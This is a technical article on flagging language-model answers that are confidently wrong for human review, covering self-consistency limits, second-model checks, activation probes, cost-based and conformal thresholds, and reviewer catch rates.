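Post-training, the further training that turns a text-continuation model into an assistant, seems to make wrong answers more rigid. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They call an error confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. This measure comes from a single answer at temperature zero, so a confident error is not necessarily self-consistent.

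Post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35, while the number of confident correct answers increased much less. For Mistral 7B, confident errors rose from 97 to 1,366 and confident correct answers from 2,378 to 4,133, so the error rate among confident answers rose from 4 to 25 percent.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because the paper's tables give different figures. One shows Qwen3-8B going from 50 to 1,768 confident errors, a 35-fold increase, while another shows a tenfold increase from 92 to 924. The clearest evidence of an increase comes from a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The base model made 63 confident errors. The number rose to 258 after training on example answers, to 621 after training on preferences between answers, and to 852 after reinforcement learning with answers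 that a program could check. Answer length hardly changed between stages, so it can't account for the rise. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors from the main comparison and confirmed 493.

Several of the paper's results bear on sampling, but they cover different sets of answers.

| Result | Answers it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer on resampling at temperature 0.7 | Confident errors by Mistral 7B | 68.4% |
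| AUROC of agreement among ten samples | 500 confident errors and 500 confident correct answers per model | 0.535 for Mistral, 0.516 for Qwen |
| Confident errors removed by a self-consistency check | Confident answers by Llama 3 8B, keeping 97.4% of the correct ones | 6.8% |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | Unclear | 0.78 for base models, 0.51 after post-training |

The 68.4 percent covers only confident errors, which were about a tenth of Mistral's errors, so it is not the share of all errors that sampling would miss. Huang and colleagues also describe it in some places as a share of errors and in others as a share of generated answers. If the second description is correct, many of these errors did show some disagreement.

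Semantic entropy's AUROC probably falls to 0.51 only on confident answers, since Janiak and colleagues measured an average of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary sets of questions. The figures for agreement also need caution. The same table lists agreement's AUPRC on Qwen as 1.000, which would require a perfect ranking and is therefore impossible with an AUROC of 0.516.

Raising Mistral's temperature from 0.7 to 1 reduced the repetition rate from 68 to 44 percent, but the AUROC of agreement rose only from 0.535 to 0.548. The extra disagreement evidently affected correct answers almost as much as wrong ones. A higher temperature can therefore raise the maximum recall while adding nearly as many false alarms.

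### Reasoning models and frontier models

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolated the effect of this step with Qwen3, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off. Two versions, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems eight times in each mode.

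For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same wrong answer:

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that give the wrong answer a. If all eight samples are wrong and split 6 to 2 between two answers, C is (30 + 2)/56, or 0.57. If all eight give the same wrong answer, C is 1.

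Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's C rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so C may have risen because the problems still missed were harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems missed at least twice both with and without reasoning. C was higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

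On average, the share of problems with fewer than half the samples correct fell from 37 to 14 percent. A review queue would therefore receive fewer errors from the reasoning mode, but the detector would probably miss a larger share of them. C compares pairs of wrong samples, not whole sets of eight, so it can't be converted into a cap on recall. Althoubi also found that token probabilities are an unreliable substitute for agreement. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability indicated a correct answer when reasoning was off but an error when it was on.

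Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests that 53 people ran for a graduate computing course, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77 percent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. Based on these rounded figures, flagging every case below 80 percent agreement would send 23 percent of cases to reviewers and catch about 29 percent of the errors. A random selection of the same size would catch 23 percent. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate, and the same rule would catch just over half of its errors while flagging 38 percent of cases.

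The course didn't record exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and again found high agreement with 48 percent accuracy. The multiple-choice format is a bigger limitation, because part of the agreement came from a tendency to choose options in certain positions, and a queue of free-text answers has no such options.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested several frontier models of 2025 on the American law-school admission test, with five samples per question. The samples disagreed on many of the questions the models got wrong, although the paper concludes that the errors are deterministic. On the larger of its two sets, with 1,037 questions, Claude Opus 4 got about 30 wrong at the first attempt, and a majority vote corrected 13 of them. A vote can correct an answer only when most of the votes differ from it, so flagging any disagreement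 would have caught at least 13 of the roughly 30 errors, or about 43 percent, at a review load of 8 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same reasoning gives at least 14 of about 25 errors at a load of 6 percent.

These commercial models are no longer the newest, and the results vary too widely to give a standard figure for the cap. A team can measure the cap on its own test set by counting the wrong answers that have a disagreement score of zero.

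### Asking another model

Another model can expose a self-consistent error if it doesn't make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

In the running example, the detector releases 750 answers, of which 30 are wrong. Suppose a second model answers the same 750 questions, repeats 3 of the 30 errors and disagrees with 15 percent of the 720 correct answers. Flagging every disagreement between the two models adds 27 errors and 108 false alarms to the queue. Recall rises from 70 to 97 percent, and the queue grows from 250 to 385 answers. Errors make up 20 percent of the added answers, compared with 28 percent of the original queue.

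The gain is smaller if the models share more mistakes. Ding compared the GPT-4.1 models with Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in a small exploratory test. For the two smaller sizes, GPT and Claude chose the same wrong options more often than expected by chance, even after allowing for how often each model picked each option. If the second model in the example repeated 15 of the 30 errors, the check would add only the other 15 to the queue, along with the 108 false alarms.

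Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, asked whether a better disagreement score would make a second model unnecessary. They trained a neural network on the pairwise comparisons among a model's ten samples to estimate the best AUROC that any score based on those comparisons could reach. The best existing score came close to the estimate in every setting. Comparing the samples with those from a second model, Llama 3 70B, raised AUROC by about 0.1 on two question sets and 0.07 on a third. A second model could help even if it was weaker than the model under test.

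However, a large verifier requires a lot of computation. If the served model has 7 billion parameters and the verifier has 70 billion, checking every question adds about ten times the original computation. Xue and colleagues reduce this computation with two thresholds. Their system releases an answer if its disagreement score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and calls the verifier only for scores in between.

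This procedure can release a self-consistent error without running the second model, because the error has a very low score. The savings are also modest, since keeping 95 percent of the gain in AUROC still required verifying 72 to 87 percent of the questions, depending on the set. For a review queue, the opposite arrangement makes more sense. People already check the answers on which the samples disagree, so the second model is most useful on the unanimous ones. For Qwen on the financial questions, that would mean verifying 83 percent of all answers.

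Asking the original model to check its own answer is cheaper, but the model may repeat its mistake. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that the frontier models that agreed most with their own outputs repeated more mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

### Reading the model's internal activations

A probe can rank unanimous answers because it doesn't depend on disagreement. Wang took the activations at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, averaged them over the words of each answer, and trained a probe on the result. Among unanimous answers on FinQA, the probe's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.77. The best single signal from the model's output, either a token probability or the model's own true-or-false judgement, reached 0.55 to 0.62.

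Wang then supposed that reviewers could check a fixed share of all answers, starting with the most suspicious. The table shows the share of errors they would catch by reviewing 20 percent of the answers.

| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All errors** | | | |
| Model's true-or-false judgement | 37% | 32% | 36% |
| Combined output signals | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Probe | 45% | 44% | 38% |
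| **Self-consistent errors only** | | | |
| Model's true-or-false judgement | 23% | 22% | 7% |
| Combined output signals | 25% | 22% | 11% |
| Probe | 40% | 33% | 26% |

A random 20 percent of the answers would contain about 20 percent of the errors of either kind. The output signals were therefore little better than chance at finding self-consistent errors for Qwen and Gemma, and worse than chance for Llama, because they ranked the visibly uncertain answers first. With the probe, reviewing 10 percent of the answers found 27 percent of all of Qwen's errors, and reviewing 30 percent found 58 percent.

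None of these policies used disagreement between samples, because Wang considered the eight extra generations per question too much computation. The shares in the first table allow a rough comparison. For Qwen, reviewing every disagreement and filling the rest of a 20 percent budget with random unanimous answers would catch about 39 percent of the errors, compared with 45 percent for the probe. For Gemma, the same approach with a 30 percent budget would catch about 57 percent, compared with 58 percent for the probe. For Llama, agreement ranked answers better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.76. The probe is clearly better only for Qwen, the model whose samples agree most.

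A team could also combine the two methods by reviewing every answer with some disagreement and using the probe to choose among the unanimous ones. Wang found that reviewing the 30 percent of Qwen's unanimous answers that the probe scored as most suspicious would catch 60 percent of the errors in unanimous answers. With the answers that show some disagreement included, the team would review 42 percent of all answers and catch about 75 percent of the errors, twice the 37 percent cap for disagreement alone. Choosing the same number of unanimous answers at random would give a recall of 56 percent. Phillips and colleagues' mixed results from combining entropy with a probe suggest that a team should test such a design on its own questions first.

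A probe needs the model's activations, which customers of commercial services usually can't see. It also learns from labelled answers to one kind of question and may not work on another. When Wang trained the probe on either FinQA or TAT-QA, a similar set based on annual reports, and tested it on the other, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probe usually did worse than the output signals. Even on its own task, a probe may rely partly on superficial features of the text. The same classifier reached an AUROC of 0.625 on activations from an untrained copy of Qwen with random weights.

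Tan and colleagues' method might make it possible to check models whose activations are unavailable. They ran one model's answers through a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a probe on Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B's activations alone had 0.874, and combining the two raised this only to 0.879. In principle, a hospital or law firm could use an open model this way to check a commercial model's answers. But Tan and colleagues tested the method only on answers from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and an open verifier may be worse at detecting a much stronger model's mistakes.

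## Setting the threshold from costs and review capacity

Whichever score it uses, a team has to decide how high that score must be before a person checks the answer. This decision depends only on costs if reviewers have time for every check worth making. Otherwise, the team has to rank the checks and leave some undone.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an answer is wrong with probability p and a missed error costs C. Releasing the answer without review then costs pC on average. Reviewing it costs c, and the reviewer catches an error with probability k, the reviewer catch rate. Some errors get through anyway, so the average total with review is c + p(1 − k)C. Reviewing is cheaper when:

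$$p>\frac{c}{kC}$$

If we measure costs in reviews, c is 1. If a missed error costs as much as 50 reviews and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors they see, the cutoff is a 1/(0.8 × 50), or 2.5 percent, chance of error. Reviewing an answer with a 4 percent chance of error avoids an average cost of 0.04 × 0.8 × 50 = 1.6 reviews, which is more than the one review it takes. At a 1 percent chance of error, it avoids a cost of only 0.4 reviews.

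Less reliable reviewers raise the cutoff. If they caught only 40 percent of errors, the cutoff would be 5 percent. The same relation holds for medical treatment, as Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) show in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. A drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1 percent of patients is worth giving only to people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10 percent. If the drug prevented a fifth, the cutoff would fall to 5 percent.

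The review cost should include any harm from delay as well as the reviewer's time. The rule also assumes that reviewers never replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### From a disagreement score to a probability

The disagreement score isn't a probability of error, but the cutoff is, so the team has to calibrate the score by finding out how often answers with a given score are wrong. The simplest way is to group labelled answers by score and calculate the share of errors in each group. The three thresholds in the running example divide its 1,000 answers into four groups.

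| Score | Wrong | All answers | Chance of error | Chance if the error rate were 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the strict threshold | 40 | 85 | 47% | 7.5% |
| Between strict and middle | 30 | 165 | 18% | 2.0% |
| Between middle and loose | 20 | 290 | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| Below the loose threshold | 10 | 460 | 2.2% | 0.2% |

With a cutoff of 2.5 percent, the team should review the first three groups and release the fourth. If a group with higher scores has fewer errors than the group below it, the likely reason is that the groups are small, and the team can merge them.

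The last column assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same when the error rate falls from 10 to 1 percent. The odds of an error in the whole set then fall from 1:9 to 1:99, so the odds in every group fall by a factor of 11. A team that kept the same threshold after switching to a more accurate model would review many answers that are now too unlikely to be wrong to justify the cost of review.

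AUROC can't reveal this kind of mistake. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves AUROC unchanged, because the patients stay in the same order. But a man with a 40 percent risk of cancer would be told his risk was 4 percent and might refuse a biopsy. They also cite a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk and was therefore less useful than giving every man at elevated risk a biopsy.

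Minimizing the number of mistakes, as described earlier, means flagging an answer only if it has more than a 50 percent chance of being wrong. In the running example, only 47 percent of even the 85 highest-scoring answers are wrong, so that rule would flag none of them.

The bottom group matters most for safety and is the hardest to calibrate. With 10 errors among 460 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of error runs from about 1.2 to 4.0 percent, so the labels are too few to show whether the group is above or below a cutoff of 2.5 percent. The group also contains the unanimous answers, whose chance of error can be high. For Qwen on Wang's financial questions it was 23 percent, which would justify reviewing every answer if a missed error cost more than about four reviews.

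### Comparing three thresholds with all or nothing

The team can check the rule by comparing the total cost of each threshold. If reviewers catch every error they see, the total cost, measured in reviews, is the number of flagged answers plus C for each missed error. At an error rate of 10 percent, the middle threshold flags 250 answers and misses 30 errors, so with C at 10 it costs 250 + 30 × 10 = 550. The strict threshold costs 85 + 60 × 10 = 685, and the loose one costs 540 + 10 × 10 = 640. Reviewing nothing costs 100 × 10 = 1,000, the same as reviewing everything.

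If 1 percent of 1,000 answers are wrong, the strict threshold flags an average of 4 wrong answers and 49.5 correct ones, and misses 6 errors. The middle threshold flags 205 answers and misses 3 errors, and the loose one flags 504 and misses 1. The table gives the total cost of each policy for 1,000 answers.

| Error rate | Cost of a missed error | No review | Strict | Middle | Loose | Full review | Cheapest |
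|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 500 | 385 | 400 | 590 | 1,000 | Strict |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 685 | 550 | 640 | 1,000 | Middle |
| 10% | 30 | 3,000 | 1,885 | 1,150 | 840 | 1,000 | Loose |
| 10% | 50 | 5,000 | 3,085 | 1,750 | 1,040 | 1,000 | Full review |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 113.5 | 235 | 514 | 1,000 | No review |
| 1% | 50 | 500 | 353.5 | 355 | 554 | 1,000 | Strict |

The totals match the rule. With perfect reviewers and a missed-error cost of 50, the cutoff is 2 percent. At a 10 percent error rate, even the bottom group is above the cutoff, at 2.2 percent, so full review has the lowest total cost. Reviewers don't need a detector to make that decision, but they can still use one to decide where to start. At a 1 percent error rate, the second group is just below the cutoff, at 1.98 percent, and the strict threshold's total cost is only 1.5 reviews lower than the middle one's. That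 difference is negligible in practice, so a hospital with spare reviewer time could choose the middle threshold and reduce its missed errors from 6 to 3.

The result can change when reviewers miss some errors. Suppose they catch 80 percent of errors, the error rate is 10 percent and a missed error costs 50. Full review then lets 20 errors through and costs 1,000 + 20 × 50 = 2,000. At the loose threshold, reviewers see 90 errors and catch 72, so 28 get through and the cost is 540 + 28 × 50 = 1,940. The bottom group is no longer worth reviewing because its 2.2 percent chance of error is below the new cutoff of 2.5 percent.

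### When the cost of an error is uncertain

Few hospitals or law firms could say whether a missed error costs as much as 20 reviews or 40, but they may not need to know this to choose a threshold. In the running example, moving from the middle to the loose threshold adds 290 reviews and finds 20 more errors, so it is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than 14.5 reviews (290/20). Repeating this calculation for each step gives the range of costs over which each policy has the lowest total cost.

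| Cheapest policy | Cost of a missed error, 10% error rate | Cost of a missed error, 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Below 2.1 | Below 13.4 |
| Strict | 2.1 to 5.5 | 13.4 to 50.5 |
| Middle | 5.5 to 14.5 | 50.5 to 149.5 |
| Loose | 14.5 to 46 | 149.5 to 496 |
| Full review | Above 46 | Above 496 |

Suppose the error rate is 10 percent and a team can agree only that missing an error is as bad as doing between 15 and 45 reviews. The team should use the loose threshold, because it gives the lowest combined loss from missed errors and reviews over that whole range.

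Medical researchers make this comparison with decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced in *Decision curve analysis*. It starts from the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, and treats that choice as a statement of how the patient weighs a missed disease against needless treatment. In a review queue, it is the cutoff from the cost rule. With r for recall, f for the false alarm rate, π for the error rate and p_t for the threshold probability, the net benefit per answer is:

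$$NB=r\pi-f(1-\pi)\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Net benefit is the share of answers that are errors caught by the detector, minus the share that are false alarms multiplied by the odds at the threshold probability. At a threshold probability of 10 percent the odds are 1:9, so the middle threshold has a net benefit of 0.07 − 0.18/9 = 0.05, equivalent to finding 50 errors in 1,000 answers with no false alarms. Reviewing every answer has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90/9 = 0, the same as reviewing none.

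With perfect reviewers, a threshold probability of 10 percent corresponds to a missed-error cost of 10 reviews. Vickers and colleagues describe the same threshold as a statement that missing a cancer is 9 times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The two descriptions agree because finding an error that costs 10 also uses up one review, leaving a gain of 9. Another medical paper, *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, uses the second convention, converting a harm ratio of 4 into a threshold probability of 1/(4 + 1), or 20 percent. Mistaking that ratio for the missed-error cost would raise the threshold to 25 percent, but the same mistake would barely change a threshold of 2 percent.

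Net benefit can also be expressed as needless reviews avoided. Dividing the middle threshold's advantage over full review, 0.05, by the odds of 1/9 gives 0.45. Using the detector at this threshold is therefore equivalent to avoiding 450 needless reviews per 1,000 answers without missing any errors. This matches the difference between 1,000 and 550 in the table of costs.

A decision curve plots each detector's net benefit against threshold probability, alongside curves for full review and no review. According to *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a classifier adds clinical value when it beats both of those defaults. The paper compares classifiers that screen for opioid misuse at threshold probabilities from 5 percent, where a missed error counts as much as 20 reviews, to 50 percent, where it counts as much as 2. That range doesn't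 cover a hospital that counts a missed error as much as 50 reviews.

Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to pick the threshold probability, such as by choosing the range where a model looks best. The team should first decide which costs are plausible and then see which policy does best across them.

### Thresholds for a target error rate

Some organisations would rather set a limit on errors than put a price on them. They can limit the selective risk, which is the share of released answers that are wrong, or they can limit released errors as a share of all answers, which *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) calls the confident-error rate. At the middle threshold, 30 of the 750 released answers are wrong, so the selective risk is 4 percent. The confident-error rate is 3 percent, because there are 1,000 answers in total.

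If the team simply picks the threshold that flags the fewest answers while meeting the limit on a tuning set, the rate on new answers tends to be higher. Conformal risk control corrects for this when the limit applies to the confident-error rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) set out the method in *Conformal Risk Control*. If the chosen threshold releases m wrong answers out of n in the labelled calibration set, the method requires that:

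$$\frac{m+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

Here α is the target, and the method selects the threshold that flags the fewest answers while meeting it. Suppose the 1,000 answers of the running example are the calibration set and the target is 5 percent. The strict threshold gives 61/1,001, or 6.1 percent, which is too high. The middle one gives 31/1,001, or 3.1 percent, so the method selects it. With a target of 3 percent, the middle threshold would narrowly fail, and the method would select the loose one. The queue would grow from 250 to 540 answers because no threshold lies between the two.

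The extra 1 stands for the next answer, which nobody has labelled. If the team knew its label, it could choose a threshold that kept the share of all n + 1 answers that are both wrong and released within the target. The new answer is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its own chance of being wrong and released would also be within the target. Since the label is unknown, the method uses the worst case and counts the new answer as wrong and released. If it isn't, the threshold may be stricter than necessary, but a stricter threshold can't increase the number of errors released.

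Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) applied the method to agreement between samples in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. Their system uses Gemini Pro to judge how similar the model's own sampled answers are, picks the answer with the most matches, and withholds it if the number of matches is below the chosen threshold. The method kept the error rate within its limits on several sets of questions. But the guarantee covers only what the labels count as an error. For trivia questions, the researchers judged an answer by how many of the reference answer's words it contained, which, like ROUGE-L, can misjudge answers.

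A team could meet the limit without a good detector by reviewing enough answers. If the error rate is 10 percent and the target is 3 percent, random scores would suffice if the team reviewed about 70 percent of answers. Gu and colleagues prove that withholding answers makes the rest more accurate only if a correct answer is more likely to be released than a wrong one, which means recall must exceed the false alarm rate. At the middle threshold, recall is 70 percent and the false alarm rate is 20 percent, so the accuracy of released answers rises from 90 to 96 percent.

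A target can also be so loose that it hardly tests the detector. Gu and colleagues report that on school arithmetic problems, their method withheld fewer than 5 percent of answers, and the answers it released were 90.1 percent accurate. Releasing every answer gave 87.4 percent accuracy when each line of reasoning was weighted by a quality score. Out of 1,000 answers, about 126 would therefore be wrong, and the method would still release at least 94 of them. It met its 10 percent error target while catching at most about a quarter of the errors. A hospital with an error rate of 1 percent could meet a 5 percent target without withholding anything.

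A hospital that wants a guarantee on recall can apply the same formula to wrong answers alone. If the calibration set contains 100 wrong answers, a threshold can miss at most 9 of them to guarantee recall of at least 90 percent, because (9 + 1)/101 is just under 10 percent. The loose threshold misses 10, so it fails. This guarantee doesn't depend on the error rate, but new errors still have to resemble those in the calibration set.

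### What the guarantee leaves open

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the guarantee of conformal risk control is an average over both the calibration data and the new case. An organisation usually calibrates once and keeps that threshold, so its true rate can be above the target. With 1,000 calibration answers, finely graded scores and a target of 3 percent, the true rate would be above 3.5 percent roughly one time in six. Angelopoulos and colleagues measured similar variation on images of growths in the gut, where they aimed to miss no more than 10 percent of the pixels in each growth. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, the average rate was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

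A team that wants assurance about its own threshold needs a wider margin. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that the usual margins for such assurance shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, while the correction in conformal risk control shrinks in proportion to 1/n. One common formula, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), gives a margin of 3.4 percentage points for 1,000 answers at 90 percent confidence (δ = 0.1), more than the 3 percent target. An exact binomial calculation gives a much smaller margin. If a team fixes its threshold in advance and finds 30 released errors in 1,000 fresh answers, it can be 90 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3.8 percent.

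Wagner (2026) used exact bounds of this kind in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, with separate sets of questions for choosing thresholds, certifying them and testing. The scores came from token probabilities and a probe, not from repeated samples. One limit was on the share of wrong answers released, which is one minus recall, and Wagner couldn't certify any such limit below 50 percent on any of five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. He attributes this to the small certification sets, which had only 18 to 22 wrong answers each, but sample size can't be the whole explanation. A detector that released none of 20 wrong answers would have had an upper bound of about 14 percent at the confidence level he used. Wagner also warns that trying several targets and reporting the one that passed invalidates the certificate.

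Selective risk needs a different guarantee. Conformal risk control relies on the fact that a more cautious threshold never does worse, but flagging ten more correct answers at the middle threshold would raise selective risk from 30/750 to 30/740. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves a guarantee that allows for this by adding a margin to the target:

$$\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

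K is the number of places in the ranking that the chosen threshold can move when one calibration answer is removed. With 1,000 answers, a target of 5 percent and an average K of 5, the margin is about one percentage point. The proof assumes that no two answers have the same score, but any score that counts matches among ten samples will produce ties. A team could break the ties at random, but K might then be large, because the share of errors hardly changes from one place to the next among tied answers.

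All of these guarantees assume that calibration answers and future answers are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If a new ward joins the hospital's system and the model gets 20 percent of its questions wrong instead of 10, a threshold with 70 percent recall will release wrong answers in 6 percent of cases instead of 3. The model must also stay the same. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states that any trained model is treated as fixed, so an unannounced update by the model's supplier would invalidate the guarantee.

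If only the mix of questions has changed, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the team can weight each calibration answer by how much more common its type has become. For other changes, the paper proves an upper bound on the error rate, but it is too loose to be useful here. For every calibration answer, the bound adds the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event, so with 1,000 answers, a difference of only 0.001 makes it exceed 100 percent.

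### A fixed number of reviews

The threshold that minimises cost or meets a target may require more reviews than an organisation can carry out. Suppose a missed error costs as much as 50 reviews and 10 percent of answers are wrong, so that reviewing every answer is cheapest, but the team can check only 250 of every 1,000. It should then rank the answers by score and check the 250 most likely to be wrong, which fixes the threshold at the score of the last answer checked. If every error does the same harm and every review takes the same time, only the ranking matters, and the score doesn't have to be calibrated.

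The hospital can still use the cost rule to check whether its review capacity is adequate. The next 290 answers in the ranking contain 20 errors, so finding each one takes 14.5 reviews on average. If a missed error costs the same as 50 reviews, the hospital should pay for more reviewers, at least enough to cover every answer above the bottom group, where finding each error takes 46 reviews.

Ranking works best when answers can wait. A law firm that checks the day's answers every evening can rank them all together, but a pharmacist may need a reply within a minute, so the system has to decide whether to flag each answer as it arrives. With a fixed threshold, the number of flags then varies from day to day. If 200 answers arrive each day and each has a 25 percent chance of being flagged, the team will get an average of 50 flags a day. A team with 50 review slots would have too few on nearly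 half of all days, and one with 60 would have too few on about 4 percent.

When answers differ in possible harm or review time, the team should rank them by expected benefit per minute of review. Suppose a discharge summary has a 20 percent chance of error and takes 30 minutes to check, while short answers about drugs each have a 4 percent chance and take 3 minutes. If the errors would be equally harmful, the drug answers should come first. In 30 minutes a reviewer could check ten of them and find 0.4 errors on average, compared with 0.2 in the summary. This ranking needs calibrated probabilities because it combines them with harm and review time.

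### Ranking by repairability and severity

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) test a ranking of this kind in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They give each answer a review value:

$$RV=\frac{\text{risk}\times\text{repairability}\times\text{severity}}{\text{review cost}}$$

This is close to the cost rule, under which an answer is reviewed when pkC/c exceeds 1. Repairability, which is how easily someone could correct the error from the available evidence, replaces the catch rate. It is high for a wrong number if the right one is in a cited table, and low for an overstated conclusion because the evidence may not point to a single correction.

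The main measure is wrong-answer exposure, the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews. It equals one minus recall at the given number of reviews. When there are more wrong answers (W) than review slots (B), no ranking can bring it below:

$$1-\frac{B}{W}$$

In the running example, a team with 85 review slots and 100 errors will miss at least 15 errors, even with a perfect ranking. With the actual detector, it misses 60. Comparing the two figures shows that 45 of the misses are due to poor ranking and 15 to limited review capacity.

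Park and colleagues built a set of 720 answers from two public datasets, one of questions about financial tables and text and the other of scientific claims. They made half of the answers wrong by altering correct ones in five ways, and assigned each type of error a repairability and a severity by hand. They allowed 144 reviews, enough for 20 percent of the answers, so at least 60 percent of the 360 errors would go unreviewed.

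| Type of error | Repairability | Severity | Share left unreviewed when ranking by review value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 1.00 | 1 | 6.7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 50.0% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78.3% |
| Mismatched conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 62.5% |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% |

The risk score came from comparing each answer with its source, not from disagreement between samples. It separated wrong from correct answers so well that ranking by risk alone already came close to the floor, so the benefit of the review-value ranking had to come from which errors reviewers saw rather than how many. To measure that benefit, Park and colleagues used fixed rules to repair the reviewed wrong answers where possible, then counted the wrong answers that remained. They also ran a smaller test on 200 answers, using risk scores from a language model. The table shows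 the results of both tests when 20 percent of answers were reviewed. The last column weights each unreviewed error by its severity.

| Test | Ranking | Errors unreviewed | Errors unrepaired | Severity-weighted errors unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720 answers | Risk | 60.5% | 88.1% | 54.9% |
| 720 answers | Risk × repairability × severity | 60.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| 200 answers | Risk | 64.0% | 75.0% | 68.8% |
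| 200 answers | Risk × repairability | 63.0% | 64.0% | 77.4% |
| 200 answers | Risk × repairability × severity | 60.0% | 72.0% | 64.3% |

In the larger test, reviewers repaired about 102 errors instead of 43 when the queue was ranked by review value, but more of the severe errors went unreviewed. Reviewers spent their time on answers with changed numbers and saw none with a distorted scope. An answer with a distorted scope might recommend a drug for children that has been tested only in adults. In the smaller test, accounting for repairability also moved severe errors down the queue, and multiplying by severity moved them back up.

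The count of repaired errors leaves out cases where a reviewer recognises a wrong answer and withholds it but can't correct it. In a high-stakes queue, withholding the answer is enough to prevent the harm. Reviewers saw at least 142 wrong answers under each ranking in the larger test. A team that could withhold all the wrong answers it saw would gain little from ranking by review value, and the errors it caught would be less severe overall. It would do better to rank by risk and severity, and to treat errors that are hard to check as taking longer to review. Park and colleagues didn't test that ranking with an estimated risk score.

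In their other results, the advantage of ranking by review value depended on the invented values. When they raised the two components of repairability by 0.2, the share of unrepaired errors under this ranking rose to 88.8 percent, slightly worse than under ranking by risk alone. The advantage persisted when they made errors rarer. With 10 percent of answers wrong and 20 percent reviewed, ranking by review value left 16.8 percent of errors unreviewed and 54.1 percent unrepaired, compared with 18.4 and 65.1 percent for risk alone. But these tests used fixed rules for every repair and involved no human reviewers.

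## What reviewers catch and how to estimate what was missed

Unlike fixed rules, human reviewers sometimes read a wrong answer and approve it. The detector in the running example flags 70 of 100 wrong answers at the middle threshold. If the reviewer catch rate is 80 percent, reviewers correct 56 of them, so the whole system has a recall of 56 percent:

$$\text{system recall}=\text{detector recall}\times\text{reviewer catch rate}=0.70\times 0.80=0.56$$

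Users then receive 44 wrong answers, of which 30 never entered the queue and 14 were approved by a reviewer. Reviewers approved 194 answers in total, so 7.2 percent of approved answers are wrong, compared with 4 percent of the 750 that nobody reviewed. A second reader would therefore find errors faster among approved answers than among unflagged ones.

The catch rate also limits what a lower threshold can achieve. If the catch rate stayed the same, reviewers would correct 72 errors at the loose threshold, but they would have to read more than twice as many answers. If the extra reading pushed the catch rate below 62 percent, they would correct fewer errors than at the stricter threshold.

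In published tests, skilled readers catch most errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which researchers inserted mistakes into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89 percent of the mistakes, and less senior doctors found 80 percent. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

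### Rare errors and frequent false alarms

Reviewers encounter errors less often when precision is low. At the middle threshold, precision falls from 28 to 3.4 percent when the overall error rate drops from 10 to 1 percent.

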